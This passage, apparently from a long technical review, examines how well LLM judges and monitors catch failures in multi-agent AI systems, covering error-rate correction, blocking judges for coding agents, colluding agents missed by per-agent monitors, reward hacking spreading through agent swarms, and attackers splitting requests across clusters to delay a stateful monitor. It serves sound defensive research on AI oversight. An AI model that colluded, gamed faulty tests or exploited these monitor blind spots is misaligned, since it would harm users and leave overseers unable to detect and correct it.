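GPT-5-mini rejected eight times as many good runs with the last method as with the first. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates of the whole judge, including its prompt and view. In the second row, Qwen caught fewer failures and also rejected more good runs, which moving a threshold can't explain.

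### Estimating the true failure rate

A manager may care less about individual alarms than about how often the desk fails. The share of runs that the judge flags, *q*, is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. But if *r* and *f* are known, the manager can correct for both. Since *q* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*, solving for *b* gives

*b = (q − f) / (r − f)*

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Gemma flags 12.12% of the 10,000 messages in the example. The correction gives (0.1212 − 0.114) / (0.838 − 0.114), or 1%, which is the true share of attacks.

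In practice, the estimate would be much less certain because Gosmar and Dahl measured the false-alarm rate on 500 harmless messages, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8.9% to 14.5%. At 8.9%, the estimated share of attacks would be 4.3%, and at any rate above 12.12% it would be negative. When failures are rare, a small error in *f* can be larger than the share of failures the manager wants to estimate.

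Low recall causes the opposite problem, because the flagged share can be far below the true failure rate. In the food-ordering study, Zhang and colleagues considered an alarm that flags 10% of cases. With a recall of 18% and no false alarms, the true failure rate would be 0.10 / 0.18, or 56%. With a recall of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would be (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.22 − 0.05), or 29%. These numbers are illustrative, since the researchers never measured the false-alarm rate, and their recall figure counts recurring patterns of faults, not conversations.

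Their actual alarm flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers found 23 defects. With *q* at zero, the correction can't produce a positive number. For example, a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a failure rate of −5%. An alarm that can't respond to a kind of failure stays silent however often that failure occurs. In that case *r* and *f* are both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

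The manager then needs other evidence, such as a person reading a random sample of logs. If 1% of runs failed, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 random logs contained no failures. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the reader would recognise a failure.

### Blocking, queuing and counting

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm blocks an action, a miss may let through something that can't be undone, while a false alarm may only make the agent try again. This can justify a low threshold for large refunds, for example, where the software could hold the payment until the planner confirms the amount and currency.

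OpenAI uses a judge that can block actions by its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge, which runs on GPT-5.4 and reviews only actions outside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the judge reviewed 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3.

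Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so the researchers used synthetic ones. The judge denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. It is uncertain how closely the synthetic actions resemble real ones.

If an alarm puts a log in a queue for human review, each false alarm uses up someone's time. An earlier OpenAI post on automated code review, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, expresses the value of showing a finding to a developer as

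*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose the refund desk spends 5.00 checking each flagged run, an uncaught failure costs 80.00, and each false alarm costs a further 1.00 in delays. If *p* is the precision, an alarm is worth checking when 80*p* − 5 − (1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must exceed 7.4%. Gemma's precision of 6.9% would be slightly too low. Checking its 1,213 alarms at five minutes each would also take a clerk about 100 hours.

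Reviewers may become less reliable as they handle more alarms, but the formula treats each check as equally reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

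Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated judge. The testers were not protecting their own systems, so they may have been less careful than usual, and they saw routine requests rather than alarms. Still, a clerk who receives alarms that are false 93% of the time could easily start dismissing them without checking.

When a judge is used to count failures, stable error rates matter more than individual mistakes. Across 30 combinations of model and method, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy was the best predictor of how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones. The judge should keep the same model, prompt and threshold. If an update raised its false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, a desk with few failures would seem to fail about two percentage points more often, even if the desk had not changed.

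### A quick screen and a closer review

Developers can reduce false alarms by giving flagged cases a second, more careful review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. On the first pass, the model answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

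| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass confirmed about 89% of the overreaching actions that the first had caught, but only about 5% of its false alarms. If one action in 100 were overreaching, precision would rise from 10% to 68%. Recall would fall, because the second pass can wrongly clear an overreaching action and does not check those that the first let through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

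In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. This error is a particular risk with a helper agent, because its instructions come from the main agent, not the user. The judge therefore also checks the handoff to the helper, which it can block, and the work the helper returns, to which it can only add a warning.

The benefit of a second stage depends on its real error rates. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* simulated a lightweight monitor that calls a judge only when a step looks suspicious. Assuming the judge caught 90% of failures with 2% false alarms, the combination kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would produce. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 54.8% with 5.2% false alarms. With those rates, the simulated combination kept only 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from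 2025, and a newer judge might come closer to the assumed rates.

### Judging an unfinished run

False alarms add up when a judge checks every span or rereads a growing log after every step. A threshold that works when the judge reads only the finished log may therefore be too low for repeated checks.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold using the highest alarm score that each successful run reaches. If 5% of successful runs ever exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate for a whole run is 5%, however many checks it includes. The method adds a margin because the developer has only a sample of runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 successful runs, and for a rate of at most 1%, at least 299.

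Looking only at the latest score wastes information. Three mediocre scores in a row may be common in failing runs and rare in successful ones, even if none of them is alarming alone. The method therefore replaces the latest score with a ratio:

*Mₜ = p(scores up to step t | run will fail) / p(scores up to step t | run will succeed)*

A model trained on old runs estimates this ratio. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%:

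| Method | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, with the threshold taken at face value | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores, with the threshold based on each run's highest score | 36% | 12% |
| Ratio, with the threshold based on each run's highest ratio | 78% | 31% |

The ratio recovered most of the lost recall while staying within the limit. A 31% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a clerk looking for rare failures, though it may be acceptable for stopping runs that are likely to waste tokens. The agents in the study worked alone, and the judges included Claude Haiku 3.5, an old, small model.

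Early-warning monitors can also work without a language model. The one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* learns what healthy runs look like and adds up small departures from them:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)*

Here *zₜ* measures how unusual step *t* is, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. One odd step has little effect on *S*, but a series of them pushes it towards the threshold. The threshold again comes from the highest values in healthy runs.

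Such thresholds don't transfer well between agent models. After calibration on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs by agents running Llama 3.1 8B, although the task and tools were the same. Its AUROC on the Llama agents was 0.53, and rose to 0.89 after recalibration on them. A refund desk that changes its agents' model should therefore recalibrate its alarms.

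Some failures also leave too little time for evidence to build up. On AFTraj, the multi-agent benchmark, the monitor ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error.

Fixed checks can be better suited to rare failures. One check in the same study tests whether a tool's result is in a form the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its true false-alarm rate below about 0.2%, and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context. The refund desk could use a similar rule to block any refund whose currency differs from that of the price.

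## Why judges miss failures spread over several agents

A fixed rule can block a refund in the wrong currency because someone thought of that failure beforehand. Judges are supposed to catch failures that nobody thought of, but they often miss those whose evidence lies in the relation between several agents. (Two independent errors in one run are a different problem, because each leaves its own evidence.) A judge might miss such a distributed failure for at least five reasons. A developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and running the judge again:

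| Why the judge misses the failure | Test | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| It sees only one agent or one action | Give it all the agents' logs, with the same instructions | Hardly, if each log looks normal |
| The standard applies only to the joint result | State the joint rule and supply everything it compares | It might work out an unwritten rule, but it can't compare a run it doesn't have |
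| Each log contains only weak evidence | Combine the judge's scores from many logs | Only until it has extracted all the evidence in each log |
| The relevant steps are far apart in a long log | Put those steps side by side and remove the rest | Probably |
| It doesn't know what normal coordination looks like | Add a sound run of the same request | It would make better use of the sound run, but it can't invent one |

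### One agent at a time

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) is a framework for testing multi-agent systems under attack, with tasks that range from web browsing to hospital scheduling. In its most informative comparison, a team of GPT-5.4 agents fixed real software issues in a shared codebase. In one condition, a single compromised agent worked against the team. In another, agents colluded, and the harm arose only from the combination of their work. The table shows how often the attack succeeded under each defence, with the same 50 tasks each time:

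| Defence | How it works | Compromised agent | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 30% |
| Security prompt | Warns the agents about attacks | 64% | 40% |
| Per-action monitor | Scores each message and tool call on its own | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian agent | Scores each message and tool call in light of that agent's history | 12% | 34% |
| Dual model | Has a model without tools summarise outside material before the acting model reads it | 48% | 24% |

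The monitor and the guardian both ran on GPT-5 Nano, a small model. They rated how suspicious each action was from 0 to 1 and blocked any action that scored 0.5 or above.

The monitor reduced the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46 to 74). It had no measured effect on the success rate of collusion, but the interval runs from 14 points lower to 14 points higher. Collusion succeeded only 30% of the time without any defence, so the monitor could be stopping nearly half of it. The monitor is very unlikely to be as effective as it was against the compromised agent, where it stopped five attacks in six. Stopping the same proportion of collusion would have lowered the success rate by 25 points, which is outside the interval. The monitor also intervened repeatedly in runs with a compromised agent but blocked almost nothing in the collusion runs.

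The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless runs, but the agents found other ways to continue and completed about as much work as before. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the wrongful blocks from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent then succeeded 30% of the time.

The guardian remembers more than the monitor does, but it keeps a separate history for each agent, so it is no better placed to detect collusion. When it scores a message from one colluding agent, it reads everything that agent has written and nothing from its partner. At the refund desk, a guardian like this could see every payment the payment agent had made but not the price that the planner looked up.

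Hagag and colleagues attribute the failure to collusion spreading harm over actions that look harmless individually. That fits their results, but two other explanations are possible. One is that GPT-5 Nano is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The other is that the published criteria for what the monitor and guardian should block cover injected instructions and compromised agents, but not collusion. Even a judge that had both agents' histories might have missed the collusion if nobody told it to look for it. Giving the guardian both histories and changing nothing else would show how much its limited view matters, but the study didn't test this.

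The result also depends on a single set of coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues tried collusion in a second setting, where agents share out work tickets, but the colluding agents gained no advantage even without a defence, so that setting couldn't test whether the defences worked. The attacks followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the defences, which probably makes the defences look better than they are. *ORBIT* is good evidence that success against one compromised agent doesn't carry over to collusion. It is weaker evidence that no judge with this view could do better, because colluding agents have to coordinate somehow and a stronger model might notice signs of this in a single log. But if a colluding agent's log looks exactly like an honest one, no model can tell them apart, as with Mohammadi's identical replies.

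### A standard for the joint result

Heng's agents together ran more commands than their shared limit allowed, but no agent broke the rule on its own. A judge given the limit and the whole team's log could easily check this. Some other rules can't be checked from a single run, even with a complete log.

Suppose the shop lets the refund desk offer either money or store credit for a late return, but forbids it from considering a customer's earlier complaints. A customer who complained last year returns a toaster late and gets store credit. The offer and every step that led to it are allowed. The desk broke the rule only if it would have offered money to the same customer had there been no complaint. To check that, someone has to compare two runs that differ only in the complaint.

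*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this kind. The rule requires two matching cases to get matching treatment, and a single run always matches itself, so every run complies when taken alone. Flagging one would therefore be a false alarm. Such a monitor can catch violations only by accepting false alarms, for example by blocking every offer after the desk has read the customer's complaints.

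In one test, a program constructed a pair of runs that broke a rule together but not separately. Nine LLM judges approved nearly all the individual actions, blocking them about as rarely as they blocked a harmless control. The same models flagged the violation when shown both runs together, so they could recognise the problem but had missed it because they judged the actions separately.

In another of their tests, the relevant evidence was in a single run. A live agent broke a consent rule in 22 of 60 runs by combining steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combination of steps eliminated the failures. All of these experiments used single agents, but the proof applies equally to a judge that reads a team's complete log.

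Dividing a company's rules among departments has a similar effect. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in teams where each agent knew only its own department's policy. Depending on the model, the agents broke rules against inferring sensitive facts from harmless-looking data in 15% to 85% of cases. The paper concludes that individual agents cannot enforce policies that span departments. But GPT-5.4's violation rate was 83.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 21.9%, so the choice of model matters even when agents don't know the other departments' policies. The models with lower rates may just share less information. A judge that was equally cautious without knowing the rules would raise false alarms.

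### Many weak signs

Sometimes each log does contain evidence, but too little to act on. Imagine a company with twenty agents that pass work to one another. If something is wrong with the way they share information, a handoff with a missing detail is slightly more common than usual. Suppose that a log with this sign is 1.5 times as likely when the system is failing as when it is sound. This number is called a likelihood ratio. For several logs, Bayes' rule gives

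*odds after reading n logs = prior odds × Λ₁ × Λ₂ × … × Λₙ*

where Λ is the likelihood ratio of each log. If 1% of such systems are failing, the prior odds are 1 to 99. One log with the sign raises them to 1.5 to 99, a probability of about 1.5%. When every log has the sign, the probability rises like this:

| Logs combined | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
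| 20 | 97% |

A judge that reads the twenty logs separately arrives at 1.5% for each one and rightly raises no alarm. Lowering its threshold to 1% would make it flag every log with a missing detail, including those from sound systems.

A real failure would rarely leave the sign in all twenty logs. Suppose the sign appears in 60% of logs from failing systems and 40% of logs from sound ones, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Each log without the sign then divides the odds of failure by 1.5. In a failing system, about twelve of the twenty logs would have the sign and eight would not. The eight cancel out eight of the twelve, so the probability of failure is only 5%. Reaching 97% would take about 100 logs, or about 400 if the sign appeared in 55% of logs from failing systems and 45% of logs from sound ones. Xu proves the same pattern for repeated runs of one system, where halving the difference between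 failing and sound behaviour roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the logs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system is failing, reading one log doesn't help us predict another. Agents in a team often violate this condition. For example, all twenty may use the same handoff template, which may leave out a detail that nobody needs. The twenty logs then contain no more evidence than one, and the correct probability is still 1.5%. If they fall into four groups of five identical logs, it is about 5%. A monitor that multiplied all twenty ratios would report 97% in both cases and raise a confident false alarm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that agents built on the same model share blind spots and biases, which makes this kind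 of dependence likely.

Judges' verdicts can also be correlated. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, two GPT-6 judges marked the same step as the first mistake in 52 of 57 runs, while three judges from different model families all agreed in only 3. A second verdict from a closely related model therefore adds little evidence, and counting it as independent overstates the case for an alarm.

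Dependence can also make logs decisive together when each is uninformative alone. In the headphones run, a price in Canadian dollars is normal and so is a payment in US dollars. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so their product is also about 1. No method of combining separate scores would find the currency error, because the two lines are suspicious only when read together. A developer can distinguish this problem from weak evidence in each log by checking whether combining the separate scores reveals the failure or only a joint reading does.

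### Relevant steps that are far apart

A judge can be given both lines and still not connect them. In the food-ordering study, recall was lower for faults that required more context, even though the whole conversation was available. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a list of 20 ways in which cooperating agents fail, describes a similar problem called an undrawn conclusion, in which an agent's own record contains every premise of a contradiction but the agent never draws the conclusion that should have changed its action. The list is about agents doing tasks rather than judges, but a judge built on a similar model could make the same mistake.

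*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared six systems that reconstruct how errors in a log led to a failure. All six scored zero on 19 logs. For 15 of these, the answer key contained no chain of errors to find. The other four were long web-research runs in which the failure tended to come from how the agent combined evidence over many steps rather than from any single error. These four are examples of difficult cases, but they are too few to measure anything, and the scoring required an exact match with the annotated structure.

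Better evidence on length comes from Xu's test with leaked customer data, in which judges compared two runs of between 2 and 64 turns. Five of the seven models did as well or better on longer runs, while the other two lost up to 39 percentage points. Because long logs are a problem for only some models, length is the most likely of the five causes to disappear as models improve. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may already handle long logs better.

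In the meantime, software can bring related facts in a log closer together by summarizing the current state. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had models keep track of changing information over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they worked from the full history, but a verified summary of the current state preserved it. Because the models were doing a task rather than judging one, it is uncertain how much a judge would gain. A summary also helps only if it keeps the right details. One that recorded the price of the headphones as "80.00", without the currency, would remove the evidence of the currency error.

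### What normal coordination looks like

A judge can misread an agent's behavior if it doesn't know how the team of agents behaves when nothing is wrong. For example, a payment agent that never questions the planner could be following its instructions or ignoring a problem. A policy checker that answers in two seconds may have skipped the policy or remembered it.

One might hope that a capable model could imagine this for itself. Xu tested that idea on the assistant that sometimes gives out another customer's data. A reliable way to detect such a leak is to repeat the request after changing the other customers' data and see whether the answer changes. The table shows the judges' average balanced accuracy:

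| What the judge has | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

The second runs that the judges imagined didn't help, because they matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The judges usually repeated the value they had already seen. A real second run helped, but most of the benefit came only when Xu also told the judges what to compare.

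Choosing what to compare is difficult. When judges compared only the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because two clean replies rarely use the same words.

This trade-off is likely to be worse for teams, because two sound runs of the refund desk may differ in the order of steps, the number of messages and the wording of every handoff. Xu shows mathematically that if a leak is equally likely to appear in any part of a reply, and each part also varies harmlessly, the best possible accuracy falls towards chance as the number of parts grows. Xu tested single assistants, not teams, but the result suggests comparing a few stable facts, such as who approved a refund, for how much and in which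 currency, and ignoring the conversation around them.

### A failure that shows only in a population

Each of the failures so far involved a few agents or a few runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) describes one that becomes visible only across a large group. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

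Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent was planted to cheat, and 64 others were planted to work honestly. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and could either cheat or work honestly.

On the first problem, 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share in that later round was 12%.

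A judge that reads one submission can detect cheating by that agent but not the spread of cheating, which depends on where the cheaters are in the network and whose work each of them had seen. Testing the agents separately would also be misleading, since only 7% cheated when they worked alone. Reid and colleagues make the more general point that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily form a safe system.

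Catching each cheat does not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer, also running on GPT-5.6 Luna, accept or reject submissions before another agent saw them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so its recall was almost perfect. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 went on to cheat, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

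The controlled experiments are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating than the comparison between neighbours. Adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Neighbours could resemble each other for other reasons. For example, agents also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail the test (14%, compared with none of those who saw an empty record).

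We don't know how often cheating spreads between agents outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the network experiments, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of his tests, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the model and the task. To find out whether its own agents behave this way, a company has to count cheats across the whole group and record which agents read each other's work.

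### Would one strong judge with every log be enough?

Some evidence suggests that judges miss these failures because developers give them too little to read. One strong judge with every log might catch more of them, but not necessarily in time. The judges that Pandey and colleagues tested recognised a violation once they saw both runs. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on single agents whose users had spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95, so spread-out harm can be detectable when it all passes through one log. But all 17 set-ups were poor at raising their first alarm after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had finished.

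Other results suggest that giving judges more of the log is not enough. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that detectors fell to chance when each agent's contribution looked normal. Joining the contributions end to end did not help, but showing how they fitted together restored detection. In Xu's test, judges with two real runs but no comparison rule reached only 65.8%. The recent models that Zhu and Pu tested usually missed the decisive step in real failed runs, even with the full logs. Finding that step is harder than noticing that something went wrong, but this is the closest available test of strong judges with complete logs.

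The logs can also be too long for a judge to read in full. One of Vaid's networks had 191 live agents that could each make up to 20 tool calls per round, or up to 15,280 calls over four rounds on a single programming problem. A judge would have to read a summary or choose which parts to open, and either could leave out the two lines that reveal the failure.

Often nobody has all the logs. A customer may send her own shopping agent to the refund desk, and the shop will never see that agent's instructions or reasoning. Reid and colleagues point out that a system built for human customers can in this way end up including agents the company doesn't control. Even complete transcripts may not show that agents are colluding. A single judge would also have no second opinion to reveal its blind spots.

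No one has yet run the experiment that would settle why judges miss these failures. It would give one of the strongest models of late 2026 naturally occurring failures from large teams of agents, along with enough runs without failures to measure false alarms. The model would judge them in three forms: each agent's log separately, all the logs joined, and all the logs with the relevant facts lined up and a rule for comparing them. If joining the logs closed most of the gap, the main problem would be that judges see only one agent's log at a time, and one strong judge might well be enough. If the judge improved only with the third form, developers would have to work out in advance which facts to line up, and the judge would still miss failures they had not foreseen.

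## Monitors that combine evidence across agents and sessions

Weak signs from many logs can add up to strong evidence, but only if someone knows which logs to combine. A large service may handle thousands of unrelated conversations an hour, and nothing marks the few that belong to the same scheme. Researchers have tried three ways to widen what a monitor sees:

| Approach | Input | Procedure | Output | What it can miss or get wrong |
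|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling logs | Requests from many accounts | Groups similar requests and adds up their suspicion scores | Allows or refuses a request | Related requests that don't resemble one another |
| Learning normal behaviour | Complete logs of one system | Learns to reproduce normal runs and measures its error on new ones | An alarm for the run | Failures that look normal, and harmless changes that don't |
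| Reading activations | Numbers from inside each agent's model | Scores each agent, then combines the scores | An alarm for the group | Agents that receive a suspicious instruction but refuse it |

### Pooling logs from many accounts

In 2025 Anthropic uncovered a misuse campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions with its agents. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) presents a monitor that is meant to combine such evidence while requests are still coming in. An ordinary monitor judges one conversation at a time, and its recall drops when people divide misuse among several accounts. The new monitor is stateful, meaning it keeps information from earlier requests across all accounts.

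Suppose fraudsters use many accounts to ask the refund desk for money back on headphones, each with a plausible story. The monitor would handle every new request like this:

1. An LLM judge reads the request and the conversation so far and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspicion. One claim might score 0.3, too low for an alarm.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
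3. Software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The software adds up the highest scores in that cluster. If it counts the top five and the limit is 1.4, five claims at 0.3 each exceed the limit.
5. A second judge prompt presents the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, whichever accounts they came from. The judge then allows or refuses the request. A request that looks suspicious enough by itself also gets this review.

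Step 3 chooses the cluster

*k = argmaxⱼ ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩*

where *eₜ* is the embedding of the new request, *cⱼ* is the centre of cluster *j*, and the brackets stand for their similarity. The software compares each request with the clusters instead of with every stored conversation, which makes the method fast enough for live traffic.

Similar requests can have an innocent common cause. A shipment of faulty headphones would also produce a cluster of similar claims, all from honest customers. The judge in step 5 has to tell the two situations apart.

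Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among ordinary conversations with coding agents and chatbots. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025 that is far behind the frontier of late 2026, did all the judging. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
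|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter settings | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter threshold | 85% | 9.0% |

The researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. These figures don't show that directly, because the gaps at the two traffic levels were measured at different false-alarm rates. They do show that the monitor's task gets harder, since with ten times as much ordinary traffic it needed a higher false-alarm rate to catch about the same share of campaigns.

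The false alarms would also be a problem in practice. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones. At a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, the monitor would interrupt about 1,170 ordinary conversations with refusals, so even if it stopped every harmful conversation, only 19% of those it interrupted would be harmful. That share would be lower in most real services, where misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

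At the higher traffic level, the stateful monitor's slowest detections took about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. This difference probably overstates the stateful monitor's speed advantage, because the measure counts a missed campaign as if it were detected at its end, and the ordinary monitor missed more campaigns. It caught 68% of them, while the stateful monitor caught 85%. The stateful monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because only a few needed the review in step 5.

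Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that requests from one campaign could be split across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to check a set of nearby clusters and show the judge only the most suspicious requests. They still expect a determined attacker could hide some of the evidence.

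The memory also helped against ordinary attempts to trick a model, because attackers reused variants of the same trick from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Lengthening a conversation beyond the first few thousand tokens did not have this effect.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A developer who wants to monitor one multi-agent system can compare each run with the system's usual behaviour. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, do this with autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs should rebuild those well and unusual runs badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the error

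*E = mean of (x − x′)²*

exceeds a threshold, where *x* is the original input and *x′* the rebuilt version.

*LumiMAS* trains one autoencoder on performance data, such as each agent's running time, token use and number of tool calls, and another on embeddings of everything the agents' models wrote. A third combines the compressed versions of both. Each covers the whole sequence of agents, so it can detect patterns that are unusual only when the agents are considered together.

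At the refund desk, the 31-second refund for the kettle would raise the autoencoder's error on performance data. The currency mistake with the headphones might not. If the desk has always refunded Canadian customers in US dollars, the training runs contain the same mistake, and the autoencoder learns it as normal.

Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications, including two trip planners, a team of agents that writes Instagram posts and a real-estate team. The test sets had 200 runs, half of them with a failure. The table shows recall and then the false-alarm rate for the applications built on CrewAI, a platform for multi-agent systems. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the judges on GPT-4o, both from 2024 and well behind current models.

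| Failure | LumiMAS, combined | LLM judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65%, 12% | 21%, 6% | 28%, 11% |
| Bias | 65%, 33% | 93%, 11% | 88%, 9% |
| Prompt injection by the user (three attacks) | 84%, 24% | 90%, 49% | 89%, 43% |
| Prompt injection through a web page | 94%, 6% | 97%, 87% | 89%, 66% |
| Poisoned database | 61%, 65% | 89%, 30% | 76%, 27% |

*LumiMAS* did much better than the judges on the malicious web page, which changed the overall pattern of the run by sending agents through link after link, but much worse on bias, which left the rest of the run looking normal. On the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones.

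On average, *LumiMAS* had a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 27%, compared with 81% and 40% for the LLM judge. It took 0.06 seconds and used no tokens, while the LLM judge took 8.4 seconds and used between 2,200 and 6,600 tokens per run. Averaged the same way, the text detector had a slightly higher recall (79%) and a lower false-alarm rate (25%) than the combined detector, mainly because it did better on the poisoned database, although Solomon and colleagues call the combined detector the most stable of their three.

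The comparison doesn't show that system-level monitoring beats judging in general, because the judges used an older model and had a narrower view, analysing each agent's input and output separately. This also lets false alarms add up across agents.

If 1% of runs failed, a false-alarm rate of 27% would mean that only about 3% of alarms were real. *LumiMAS* therefore passes flagged logs to a language model that identifies the type of failure or dismisses the alarm, similar to the closer second review in Anthropic's coding tool. This step cut false alarms by about 60% on average. At the same 1% failure rate, only about 7% of the remaining alarms would be real, even if the model never dismissed a real failure.

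Training takes just over an hour on an ordinary processor, so collecting normal runs probably takes more effort. Developers also need some known failures to set the alarm threshold, which Solomon and colleagues chose using 200 labelled runs, half of them faulty. Replacing an agent's tools required retraining, but rewording a task without changing its meaning usually did not.

### Reading the agents' activations

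Colluding agents may leave nothing unusual in the log. A probe is a simple classifier that checks for a pattern in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to whole groups of agents. Its benchmark, NARCBench, first appeared in April 2026.

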